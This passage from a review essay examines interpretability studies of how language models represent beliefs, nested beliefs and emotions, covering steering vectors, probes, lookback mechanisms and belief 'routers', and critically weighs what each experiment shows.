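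This result is the best reply to the worry about cues. Evelyn's story never says that she "does not see" anything, so a direction that encoded only that phrase should not have helped. The direction could still encode something like "this person's information is out of date", and overall accuracy on ToMi rose by only about two points, to 67.9%. A stricter test would add that the coworker told Noor about the swap. The story would still say that Noor did not see the swap, but she would no longer have a false belief.

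### A different way to steer

Bortoletto and colleagues found that the method Zhu and colleagues used had modest effects on Llama-2. They got larger ones with contrastive activation addition, which needs no probes. It takes the average difference in the residual stream between a positive and a negative statement of belief after the same story:

*v* = average of [*a*(story, positive statement) − *a*(story, negative statement)]

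They multiplied *v* by a chosen strength and added it at each token of the answer. They calculated it from the original type of question and applied it to all three types. These are the shares of stories for which two of the models got both versions right:

| Question | Llama-2-13B-chat | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| What does the character believe? | 47% → 91% | 78% → 95% |
| What will the character do? | 38% → 54% | 48% → 73% |
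| What does the action reveal? | 31% → 87% | 32% → 83% |

Every story gets the same vector, so the vector can't contain the information that Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk. It can only help the model use information it has already computed, or remove some obstacle to answering. The gains are therefore impressive, but there are several reasons for caution.

First, the strength and layer of the steering varied between questions, and even between true and false beliefs on the same question, so the separate scores for true and false beliefs may come from different interventions. This makes the share with both right the safer measure. Second, some models had plenty of room to improve for reasons unrelated to belief. Without steering, Llama-2-7B and three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% on every measure. This suggests that they always chose the same answer letter, and anything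 that changed this pattern could have raised their scores.

The two methods also differ in which questions they help with most. In both models in the table, the vector helped much more with questions about what an action reveals than with questions about what the character will do. Zhu and colleagues found the reverse in Mistral. Questions about what an action reveals end by asking what the character believes, just like the questions that supplied the vector, so part of the vector's effect may depend on the wording of the answers. If both methods had isolated a single representation of belief, their results would probably be more alike.

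Bortoletto and colleagues also ran a control in which nothing relevant changes in the story, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. Steering improved accuracy here too, which they take as a sign that steering does no harm. It could equally mean that the vector improves answers in general, not just those about false beliefs. The figures are suspect because they are identical to those for the true-belief questions for all 12 models.

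### Watching agents in a grid

Text usually states or implies what a character saw. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that also process video. They made 1,296 short clips, with accompanying text, of two agents in a grid of three rooms. An agent can't perceive what happens behind a closed door. With both video and text, GPT-4o got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones. It nearly always answered as if the agent had missed the change, even when the door was open.

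They trained probes on the attention heads of two smaller models and steered the models as Zhu and colleagues had. Before steering, LLaVA-Next-Video got 53.2% of true beliefs and 42.8% of false ones right, but it got both versions right in only 0.8% of pairs. It almost always gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed. Steering raised the share of pairs with both right to 22.0%. When the model received only the video, with no sentence as a cue, the share rose from 0.4% to 16.4%. These results extend the method to video, although a closed door is also a cue, and the steered model still failed on most pairs.

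The other model, Qwen2-VL, improved from 26.6% to 60.4% on true beliefs while staying at about 97% on false ones. The reported share of pairs with both right, 31.2%, is inconsistent with these scores, since it would have to be at least 57.8%. The probes' "true" label covered both using the right agent's perspective and drawing the right conclusion, so the direction may partly represent a correct account of the scene.

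### Reading and training mental states in negotiations

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) moved from stories to conversations in which two people bargain over food, water and firewood. They gave the conversation to one copy of a model and passed the activations from one of its layers to a second copy, which then answered questions about what each person believed, wanted or intended.

With Llama-3-8B, the second copy did best on the earliest layers. It correctly identified one person's desires 40.8% of the time using activations from layer 2, but 2.4% using those from layer 24. Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes mental states mainly in its early layers, whereas Zhu and colleagues found the character's belief in the middle ones.

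The difference probably comes from the probe. The second copy is a whole language model, and activations from an early layer are still close to the original words, so it could recover much of the conversation and infer the desires from that. It did about as well from layer 2 as the ordinary model did, at 39.8%. The poor results from later layers may likewise mean that the second copy cannot interpret those activations, not that the information is gone.

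CoSToM then trains small sets of extra parameters in the first copy so that the second copy answers more questions correctly. This "steering" differs from the usual kind, which adds a direction to the activations. Accuracy on the same person's desires at layer 24 rose from 2.4% to 51.5%. This shows that training with labelled mental states can put such information at that layer, but it is weak evidence of what the model had learned from predicting text.

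After this training, the second copy used the first copy's activations for a different task, writing the next turn of a negotiation. On a scale from 0 to 1, human judges scored the theory of mind in its replies at 0.485, compared with 0.165 for the ordinary model. A version that also had extra parameters trained across all the second copy's layers scored 0.310. So a model can use activations trained for questions about mental states to write replies, at least within the same kind of negotiation. This is a form of reuse, but the researchers built it by training on 1,335 labelled examples.

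## How does a model work out who believes what?

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced step by step how a model gets from the sentences of a story to the right belief for each person, which probes and steering don't show. The study mainly used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, but "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, because nothing in the story indicates that he saw Carla fill it.

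### Finding the beer

The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, using what Prakash and colleagues call ordering IDs. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second. A label takes up only a few directions in the residual stream and is separate from the word it belongs to. Bob would have the same label if his name were David, but a different one if Carla's sentence came first.

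The labels are useful because of how attention heads choose what to copy. At the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and it compares this query with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier token:

weight on an earlier token ∝ exp(*q* · *k* / √*d*)

Here *q* is the query, *k* is the key and *d* is the number of entries in each. The head copies mostly from the tokens whose keys best match its query.

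Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model puts two copies of one label in different places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. Because both copies come from the same label, the query made from the pointer matches the key made from the address, and an attention head brings the payload forward to the later token. A cloakroom works in much the same way. Half of a numbered ticket goes on the coat and the guest keeps the other half, so the attendant can find the coat by matching the numbers, even though the number doesn't describe the coat.

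The model answers the question about Bob and the bottle with two lookbacks. While reading the story, it copies the labels of Bob ("first character") and the bottle ("first container") to the token "beer", which also holds beer's own label ("first drink"). Together, the three labels record that Bob, the bottle and the beer belong together. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. In the binding lookback, these labels match the pair at "beer", and the model fetches the payload, which is the label "first drink". In the answer lookback, that label becomes the pointer. It matches the same label at "beer", and the model fetches the word "beer".

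| Layers | Tokens | What the activations carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers | Their own ordering labels |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The labels of the matching character and container, and the drink's own label |
| 34–52 | The last token of the prompt | The label of the correct drink |
| 52–56 | The last token of the prompt | The drink itself replaces its label |

Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model would store labels in a story. The model processes the story before the question, so it can't yet determine which facts it will need. Storing labels beside anything that might matter takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

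### An answer that neither story gives

The layer ranges in the table come from interchange interventions. The most convincing one uses two stories, both with a question about Carla's cup. In the first, the answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. In the other, Carla fills her cup with tea and then Bob fills his bottle with something else, so the answer is "tea", the first drink in the story. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story and let the model finish.

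If those activations already contained the answer, the output should change from "coffee" to "tea". It did so in all 80 test cases when they copied from layers after 56. But when they copied from any layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories and doesn't appear in the tea story. The activations must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was processing. Neither a memorized answer nor a mechanism that had already copied the right word could produce this result.

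With only two drinks, it is hard to tell a pointer to the first one from a general bias towards the earlier part of the story. Sahin and colleagues raise this problem about their own experiments and recommend using at least three candidates. Prakash and colleagues repeated their interventions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and the results fitted the same account.

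They also tested the binding lookback. They copied activations from a version with the two sentences in reverse order, which gave the token "beer" the labels it would have had if Bob's sentence had come second, and did the same for "coffee". The question was still about Carla and her cup, whose labels now matched those at "beer". When they copied the activations in layers 33–38, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer".

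A further experiment swapped the labels at the names and containers. This alone had little effect on the answer, because the model made both the address and the pointer from the swapped labels, so they still matched. When the researchers also held the drink tokens fixed, only the pointer changed. It then matched the other drink's address, so the answer switched to that drink. This pattern would be hard to explain if the model did not match labels in some form.

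### When Bob can see Carla

Some versions of the story add two sentences: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now believes that the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback. The model forms a label for the relation between the two characters at the sentence that describes it. One copy of the label stays there as an address, and another moves to the question as a pointer. When they match, the model fetches information about Carla, so it can treat her actions as known to Bob.

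To test this, they ran the model on a story in which Bob can't see Carla and copied in activations from its run on a story in which the observing character can see the other. They wanted to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

| Where they copied activations | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and the tokens after it | After 31 |
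| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked alone, but the two worked together. Prakash and colleagues explain that changing only one place leaves the address and the pointer mismatched, so the lookback fails. However, a similar result would appear if information simply moved from the sentence to the question over those layers, because changing either place alone would affect only part of that information. The result is therefore good evidence about when the transfer happens, but weaker evidence that it works by matching labels.

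It is also uncertain what the model fetches. The researchers suspect that it fetches Carla's ordering label, which would then lead to her drink. When they stopped the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the intervention worked less well, even if they lifted the block soon after layer 15, by which point the characters' labels should be in place. So that sentence seems to gather something else that matters. The researchers call their conclusion speculation, and it is hard to be more certain using stories with two characters, because "Bob knows what Carla did" and "Bob knows what everyone did" give the same answers when Carla is the only other person.

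### What the restaurant stories leave out

Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model answered correctly. The account therefore describes how these models succeed but does little to explain why they so often fail on other tests. The stories come from four templates, though the names, containers and contents vary. Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models and studied the only three that scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who can see whom. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models they excluded, scored 72% without those sentences and 31% with them. When a story had three characters, even the three chosen models could not reliably handle the sentences about visibility, so nobody has tested the third lookback on a larger cast.

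A more basic limitation is that no character in the stories ever holds a false belief. Bob has either a true belief about a container or no belief. The prompt also explains how beliefs work, including that characters form them only by doing something or observing it. A model could do well by tracking who filled what and what each person saw, and answering "unknown" for everything else. That is a useful part of theory of mind, but false-belief tasks were designed to test more than this.

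Prakash and colleagues also ran a smaller set of interventions on BigToM, whose stories include false beliefs about swapped milk. Pointers had their effect in layers 33–51, and the answer appeared after layer 59, much as in the restaurant stories. Copying activations between true-belief and false-belief stories switched the answer as predicted. This is preliminary evidence that the same kind of computation handles false beliefs. But the directions that carried the pointer in BigToM were very different from those in the restaurant stories. This result is evidence against a social world model if such a model has to reuse the same representations, and not only the same general procedure.

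Ordering labels also become less reliable in long texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with questions such as who loves pie. In lists of 20 facts, order determined the answer near the beginning and the end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. There the models relied more on the words themselves, such as by finding the fact containing "pie", or on a direct pointer to the answer. A combination of all three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. None of these lists is about beliefs, but a model keeping track of a novel's cast probably can't rely on ordering labels alone.

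### A slot and a router

Steele and colleagues studied beliefs that conflict with reality, which the restaurant stories leave out. When the text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red, the model has to keep both colours available. Steele and colleagues argue that it stores both in the same format, in what they call a value slot, rather than marking "blue" as Anna's belief and "red" as the truth. In their account, a separate component at the end of the question, the router, selects which colour to use.

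They looked for the slot with interchange interventions that copied only a small part of the activations, eight dimensions in their main search. The aim was to find a part that changes the answer to another colour. They trained it on one kind of question and then tried it on another:

transfer = (effect on the other kind of question − effect of a random part) / (effect on its own kind − effect of a random part)

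A score of 1 means the part works as well on the new questions, and 0 means it works no better than a random part.

One comparison was between stated beliefs, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue," and beliefs the model has to infer. For example, if Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. In base models, transfer between the two kinds was between 0.74 and 0.97. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 0.47 from stated to inferred beliefs and 0.89 in the other direction. Steele and colleagues suggest that further training had strengthened a part specific to inferred beliefs.

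A part trained to change what Anna thinks also changed answers about the cup's real colour. This second effect was 89–95% as large as the first, except in one direction in the OLMo 2 model, where it was 85%. The previous result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks alone for one representation of belief that a model can reach in two ways, or, in Whiten's terms, for two cues leading to a single inner state.

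The slot may therefore be little more than the model's code for colours. If that code is the same wherever a colour appears, transfer between stated beliefs, inferred beliefs and facts would be high. The size of the shared part fits this reading. It has about three dimensions, the number needed to place four colours at equal distances from one another. Results were similar with materials instead of colours, so the slot isn't limited to colour, but a general code for properties would explain that too. Steele and colleagues call the slot generic. The transfer between stated and inferred beliefs shows that both end in a value of the same format, but not that they share a representation of belief.

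To test whether inferring a belief involves an extra step, researchers edited the text rather than the model's activations. Changing which painter Carol saw flipped Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases, and the rate was similar in a larger Qwen model and in Mistral-7B. When the text stated a belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95–100% of cases. Any system that answers correctly would produce these results, because Carol's inferred belief depends on what she saw and a stated belief doesn't. The results confirm that the models use the information about who saw what, but don't show where inside the model the extra step occurs.

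GPT-4o-mini also gave sensible answers when the two kinds of information conflicted. If a text stated a belief and the character then saw someone paint the object another colour, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time. If the character didn't see the painting, the model kept the stated belief 84% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating the last colour in the text.

### What the router selects

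The evidence for the router is more distinctive. Suppose the story again has Anna believing that the cup is blue when it is red, and the model has to complete "The cup is". Without intervention, it usually answers "red". Steele and colleagues replaced a small part of the activations at the last token with the corresponding part from a different text, such as one in which somebody believes a bowl is green. In every test case the answer became "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than "green", as it would have if the copied part carried a colour. Copying the same part from a text about a real colour turned answers about Anna's belief into answers about reality.

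The two parts were largely separate. Using the belief part to select reality, or the reality part to select belief, recovered at most 28% of the effect. The models also depended on these parts in ordinary runs. When the researchers removed the belief part from OLMo 2, accuracy on questions about belief fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing the reality part lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random part of the same size, or the part meant for the other question, changed accuracy very little.

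One check failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief part into a question already about a belief should make no difference, but it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues traced this to donor texts that produce slightly unusual activations. This suggests that the copied part contains more than a belief setting, though it doesn't explain why the other interventions worked so cleanly.

The model has to register whether the question contains "Anna thinks" or "In fact", and the router may simply be how it does so. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't a detector for one verb, but it could still be a general signal that the question asks for something other than the plain facts. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), by the same researchers, reports that the routing machinery also works for other such contexts,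 which leaves open whether it is specific to minds.

### Do the two accounts fit together?

The lookback experiments and the router experiments test different halves of the question of who believes what.

| | Lookback | Slot and router |
|---|---|---|
| Main stories | Two people, each with a drink | One person and one object |
| Can a belief be false? | Not in the restaurant | Yes |
| What the model must select | The right person's knowledge | Belief or reality |
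| What remains untested | Most of the process for false beliefs | How the model selects among several people's beliefs |

The lookback account explains how the model distinguishes Bob from Carla, because the address in a lookback includes the character's label. The router explains how the model distinguishes a belief from the truth. If Anna thinks a cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is really red, the model would need both mechanisms, because a signal that means only "belief" doesn't indicate whether the belief is Anna's or Ben's.

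The two accounts could easily describe parts of one mechanism. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback fills the slot when a belief has to be inferred, and that a stated belief goes into it directly. They also think the router may be close to the pointer that starts a lookback. The key interventions have similar results. Copying a pointer makes the model answer "beer", and copying a router makes it answer "blue". In both cases, the answer comes from the story that received the copied activations, not the one they came from.

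The router probably isn't an ordering label, though. Steele and colleagues put the belief and the fact in random order, so "the first colour" would pick out the belief only about half the time, whereas the router always picked it out. The router may instead determine which label the model looks up. Sahin and colleagues similarly propose that a signal they found selects between the old and the current value, and that a lookback fetches the selected value.

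Nobody has tested these links directly. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues write that their work on belief shows that the lookback and the router are two stages of one mechanism. In the work on belief itself, they are more careful and write that someone would first have to test whether the router acts on the queries and keys that attention heads compare. They also acknowledge on their project page that they have not traced the step that infers a belief to any particular attention head. A good test would use the story about Anna, Ben and the red cup. Changing the router should switch the answer between belief and reality, changing a character's label should switch it between Anna and Ben, and each change should redirect the attention heads to the predicted word.

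### Between 3 and 7 billion parameters

Steele and colleagues ran most of their interventions on models with 7 billion parameters or more because smaller ones couldn't do the task reliably. On stories like the one about Carol and the two painters, models from three families failed with about 3 billion parameters, while models from three families succeeded with 7 billion. Qwen is the only family in both groups, so only its improvement can't be due to a change of family.

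Overall accuracy alone would have hidden some of the failures. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 87% right, but its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with one order of events than with the other. It was partly relying on which colour came last. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model depended entirely on order.

The limit depends partly on the prompt. With four worked examples, the small Qwen model reached 87%, and the order no longer mattered. It could evidently work out what Carol saw, but did not do so reliably without the examples. When a belief conflicted with reality, examples raised the 7-billion-parameter base model to about 95%, but the smaller model picked up another strategy that depended on order. Keeping a belief separate from a conflicting fact therefore seems harder than working out what someone saw.

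These numbers don't mark a general threshold for belief tracking. On the passages about David's wine, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model hardly responded to what David had seen when the last sentence used an action verb, and most models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did badly on the restaurant scenario. Some of the components also appear in smaller models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters can keep track of entities in stories, and the companion paper reports a working router in three models with about 3 billion. Models may develop the components at much smaller sizes than they need to combine them reliably.

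### Is rereading the same as representing?

On both accounts, the model leaves values and labels in the text and goes back to them when asked a question, rather than keeping a finished record of each person's beliefs. Studies of plain entity tracking suggest the same. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models a story in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and someone swaps the contents. A model could update both boxes immediately, or it could keep the original facts and apply the swap only when asked about a box.

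The evidence favoured the second possibility. When the question was about Box R, the word "sock" reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, without passing through an updated record for the box. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with probes. Probes for the contents of all the boxes scored below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12, so they covered at most about a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score. Probes for the box in the question scored close to 0.9, where chance was about 0.5, and covered about four fifths of that distance.

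In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues also had trouble finding a single place where the values they studied persisted. In scenes with two objects, a probe at one object could decode that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's. The difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

Before anyone asks what Bob believes, the labels at "beer" already identify which character goes with which container and drink, so the model has done much of the processing needed to answer. It seems too strict to say that the model has only an indexed copy of the story until the question comes, and no representation of Bob's belief. People don't keep in mind what every acquaintance believes about every object either, and often work it out when they need it. The definition of a world model given by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also doesn't require a state to last or to be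 located at a single token.

What the model computes after the question matters more than when it does so. In layers 34–52 the last token carries the label "the first drink", but the experiments don't show that this label would differ if the question were simply what the bottle contains. If the model represents Anna's belief, it does so through a combination of a value, a router setting and perhaps a label for Anna. This is a reasonable way to represent a belief, since the same parts can be combined for any person and any value. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether this combination meets criteria such as those of Herrmann and Levinstein.

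Such a combination should also affect more than one kind of answer, but there is little evidence that it does. In all of these belief experiments, the model only has to name the content of the belief, such as a drink or a colour, and never has to predict what the person will do. A test in the companion paper gives some reason to doubt that the effect would be so broad, although the test wasn't about belief. The text gave an object a colour and a rule for sorting objects, with blue and green ones going to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In a small Qwen model, one part of the activations changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. A different part changed who received the object every time, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clear in a Falcon model, where the part that changed the reported colour also changed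 the recipient in 49% of cases.

If beliefs work like this, an intervention could change a model's answer about what Bob believes without changing its prediction of what he will do. That would resemble GPT-5's answers about Mary, which described her as unaware of the mould but often predicted that she would report it. The restaurant story could test this. Suppose Bob can see Carla, and a customer asks him for a beer. After researchers swap the labels at "beer" and "coffee", the model should answer that Bob believes the beer is in the cup. If the labels work as a belief, it should also predict that he will reach for the cup.

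## Do models represent desires, emotions and beliefs about beliefs?

Most of the evidence from inside language models concerns simple beliefs about where an object is, what colour it is or what a cup contains. A social world model would need much more. Understanding Luca's remark about the traffic requires recognizing that he is fed up, and people constantly keep track of what others want and what they think of each other. Researchers have some internal evidence about nested beliefs and more about emotions, but very little about desires and intentions.

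### Nested questions with shallow answers

A model can answer a question about nested beliefs correctly without representing one belief inside another. Suppose Amy and Ben watch Dan put a cake on the table. Ben leaves, and Amy watches Dan move the cake to the fridge. Amy thinks the cake is in the fridge, but she thinks Ben thinks it is on the table. If Ben had stayed and they had watched the move together, Amy would think the cake is in the fridge and that Ben thinks so too. The answer would be "the fridge" even for a question with three layers of belief, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Amy thinks the cake is?", so a model could answer correctly by tracking only the cake's location.

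*Beyond Belief Nesting* measures this difference with a quantity called effective order. Take a question with *k* layers and shorten it to its first layer ("Amy thinks"), its first two ("Amy thinks Ben thinks"), and so on. Let *s*ⱼ be the latest event that settles the answer to the version with *j* layers. Then

effective order = number of different events among *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ

Only three of the 120 four-layer questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used test, have full effective order, meaning that a different event settles each of the question's four versions. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter version or is the object's real location. High scores on such tests therefore tell us little about whether models represent nested beliefs.

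On new stories whose questions all have full effective order, models and people had these accuracies when they answered in their own words:

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
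| People | 58.3% | 31.7% | 58.3% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

The human figures come from only 20 people, who read three of the stories and could not look back at them. They missed many questions about a single belief, so memory probably accounted for much of their difficulty.

The models gave these answers without extended thinking. With it, their average rose to 60.5% on four layers and 57.9% on five. The question format mattered even more for Claude. Its accuracy on the prose versions of the stories rose from 35.2% to 89.2% when the questions came with seven options, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed. The wrong options could include the object's real location and answers to shorter versions of the question, so Claude probably didn't succeed just by ruling out absurd ones, and its low score in the table is a poor measure of what it can work out.

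When the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B got four-layer questions wrong, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a version with fewer layers. The researchers then stopped the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph of the story at a time. Correct answers depended mainly on the paragraph that settled the full question. Shallower answers usually depended most on the paragraph that settled the shallower question, and hiding the paragraph that settled the full question had almost no effect on them.

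So the models seem to look up one event, and sometimes choose the wrong one. They could do this without representing a belief within a belief. In interchange interventions on three-layer questions, information about each person moved directly from that person's name to the last token, without passing through the other names. A model that gathers all three names and then searches for a matching event would show this pattern. *Beyond Belief Nesting* cautions that these interventions do not rule out intermediate nested representations.

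### A router for "Anna thinks Ben thinks"

Steele and colleagues traced simple beliefs to a shared value slot and a router that selects belief or reality. They have also looked for the structure behind beliefs about beliefs. In their basic story, Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is".

Base models with up to 32 billion parameters failed, usually answering with the real colour. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% as a base model and 94% after further training to follow instructions. But the base model reached 99% when the prompt led it through two steps, first Ben's belief, then Anna's belief about it, so it could evidently carry out the steps with help. Accuracy also depended on the story. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on one kind of nested false-belief story but only 57–65% on another, in which someone moves an object.

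In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a part of the activations trained to change answers about what someone thinks also changed answers about what one person thinks another thinks. It had 90% as much effect on the nested question as on the simple one. A part trained on the nested question had 100% as much effect on the simple one. This is weak evidence of anything special to nesting, because the part trained on simple beliefs also controls answers about real colours. Also, in the basic story, "Ben thinks" and "Anna thinks Ben thinks" have the same answer, so a model could answer the nested question correctly by ignoring Anna.

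The router test avoided this problem by using stories about deception, in which Ben's actual belief differs from the one Anna attributes to him. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, the nested question and the question about Ben's own belief had separate routers, and neither router affected the other question, so the model distinguishes the two internally. Steele and colleagues call these results preliminary because the slot result and the router result each come from a single, different model.

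A separate router is not yet evidence that the model builds "Anna thinks Ben thinks" out of "Ben thinks". The lack of transfer might even suggest that it doesn't, although the search targets whatever distinguishes the two questions and so would tend to miss any part they share. In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for phrases such as "used to believe", which also have their own router. A painting of a photograph has its own router too, which suggests that the pattern applies to nested contexts in general, not specifically to minds.

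### A network trained only on simple beliefs

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested whether a network that learns about simple beliefs can handle nested ones without further training. They trained their main network, which had 370 million parameters, from scratch on about a million artificial stories for each setting. In these stories, characters leave a room one by one and may move an object as they go. Every training question was about what one character thinks.

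The network learned to answer these questions almost perfectly and was then tested on nested questions for the first time. With four characters and three containers, it correctly answered 78.7% of two-layer questions and 69.3% of three-layer questions. Guessing would score 33.3%, so Wang and Wang conclude that the network had generalized spontaneously to nested belief.

But a very simple rule does much better than guessing. By the researchers' definition of a correct answer, Anna knows what Ben thinks if she was still in the room when he left. If she wasn't, the correct answer to "What does Anna think Ben thinks?" is whatever Anna thinks herself. In the stories with four characters, Anna's own belief is the correct answer by definition for 8 of the 12 possible ordered pairs. For the other 4, it matches Ben's about a third of the time by chance. A network that ignored Ben and always answered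 with Anna's belief would therefore score

(8 + 4 × 1/3) / 12 ≈ 77.8%

This is almost the same as the network's score. By the same calculation, the rule would beat the network in ten of the 12 combinations of characters, interactions and containers, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Larger networks, with about a billion parameters, scored above 80%, so they may have learned more than this rule. Accuracy on questions where Anna saw Ben leave and their beliefs differ would be more informative, because the rule always fails on those questions.

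Even a convincing result would show only that a transformer can extend simple beliefs to nested ones without broad knowledge of the world. This network was trained on only one kind of story and given the correct answer to every training question, so the result would be limited evidence that large language models learn to do the same from ordinary text.

### Emotion without emotion words

Emotion is easier to find in activations than belief, partly because a probe can succeed by detecting emotional words such as "furious" or "tears". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) therefore compared texts full of such words with clinical vignettes that convey emotion through the situation alone. In all six model variants, probes trained on the vignettes transferred better to the texts with emotional words than probes trained on those texts did to the vignettes. Probes trained on ordinary emotional text thus learn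 to rely partly on vocabulary, but the models also encode something about emotion that doesn't depend on it. On the vignettes, detecting that a text was emotional was also separable from identifying which of eight emotions it conveyed.

This still doesn't separate a person's feelings from the usual mood of a situation. A funeral suggests grief regardless of who attends. A better test would describe a funeral with a grieving widow and a secretly delighted heir, and check whether the model represents the heir's delight separately from the widow's grief.

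Steering experiments show that emotion directions affect what models write. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used them to change the emotional tone of sentences and answers from Gemma-2-9B. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotion directions were spread over many layers and that probes trained on artificial texts worked well on real ones. Its steering method also worked in several languages. The average shift was weakest in Hindi, at about 50%, and was over 80% on German theatre texts.

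Other attempts were less successful. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters, blind to the steering direction, all agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended. Steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity, which shows that the direction promotes angry words but is little evidence that it represents anyone's anger. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) separated emotions in small models, but the directions were not organized from pleasant to unpleasant, and steering a Qwen model produced Chinese-language tokens.

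Changing the tone of a model's writing is also a limited test of whether the model reuses an emotion representation. If a direction represents Maria's sadness, adding it should change the model's answer about how she feels and its prediction of whether she will go to the party, without making the model describe Ben as sad too.

Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, conclude that emotional processing mediates theory of mind. They steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 BigToM stories, which raised its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 32.5% to 46.7%. They also ran probes for 45 mental activities on its activations. The scores for perceiving and valuing emotions rose by more than two points each, while those for questioning and for narrowing down an answer fell.

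The result shows only that accuracy and the emotion-related activations changed together. Establishing mediation would require holding those activations fixed while steering and checking whether the improvement disappears. BigToM questions normally have two options, so even the steered model scored slightly below chance. Steering may just have reduced a bias towards one kind of answer.

### Whose feeling is it?

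A cheerful user can ask a chatbot with a calm persona to continue a story about a grieving character. A model could use one representation of sadness for the user, the persona and the character, but it would also need to keep track of whose sadness it is. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2006 definition of human empathy, by Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer, that has a similar requirement. Someone who feels empathy shares another person's feeling and knows that the other person is its source. Sharing the feeling without knowing its source is emotional contagion, as when a baby cries because others are crying.

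None of these emotion studies tests whether the model uses one representation for the emotions of characters, the user and its own persona. A direction that responds to any sad text and makes the model write sadly is closer to emotional contagion than to a representation of a particular person's sadness. Researchers could test whether the model represents who feels what by using a conversation in which the user is angry about a story whose hero is happy. If it does, swapping the parts of the activations that mark the two people should swap the model's answers about their feelings without changing the tone of its reply.

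*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct processes a user's emotion. A probe on layer 11 identified the emotion in messages it had not been trained on with 63.6% accuracy. While writing its reply, the model gave each emotion-related word 1.89 times as much attention as it gave the user's other words. But in 77% of examples, the reply matched the user's emotion less closely than the user's message did, with the largest drops for "angry" and "furious". This is not necessarily a failure, since a good reply to an angry customer is usually calm. However, a model could reply calmly either because it detected the anger or because it didn't, so the drop doesn't show whether the model used the emotion in its reply. Steering the represented emotion and checking whether the reply changes appropriately would be a more useful test.

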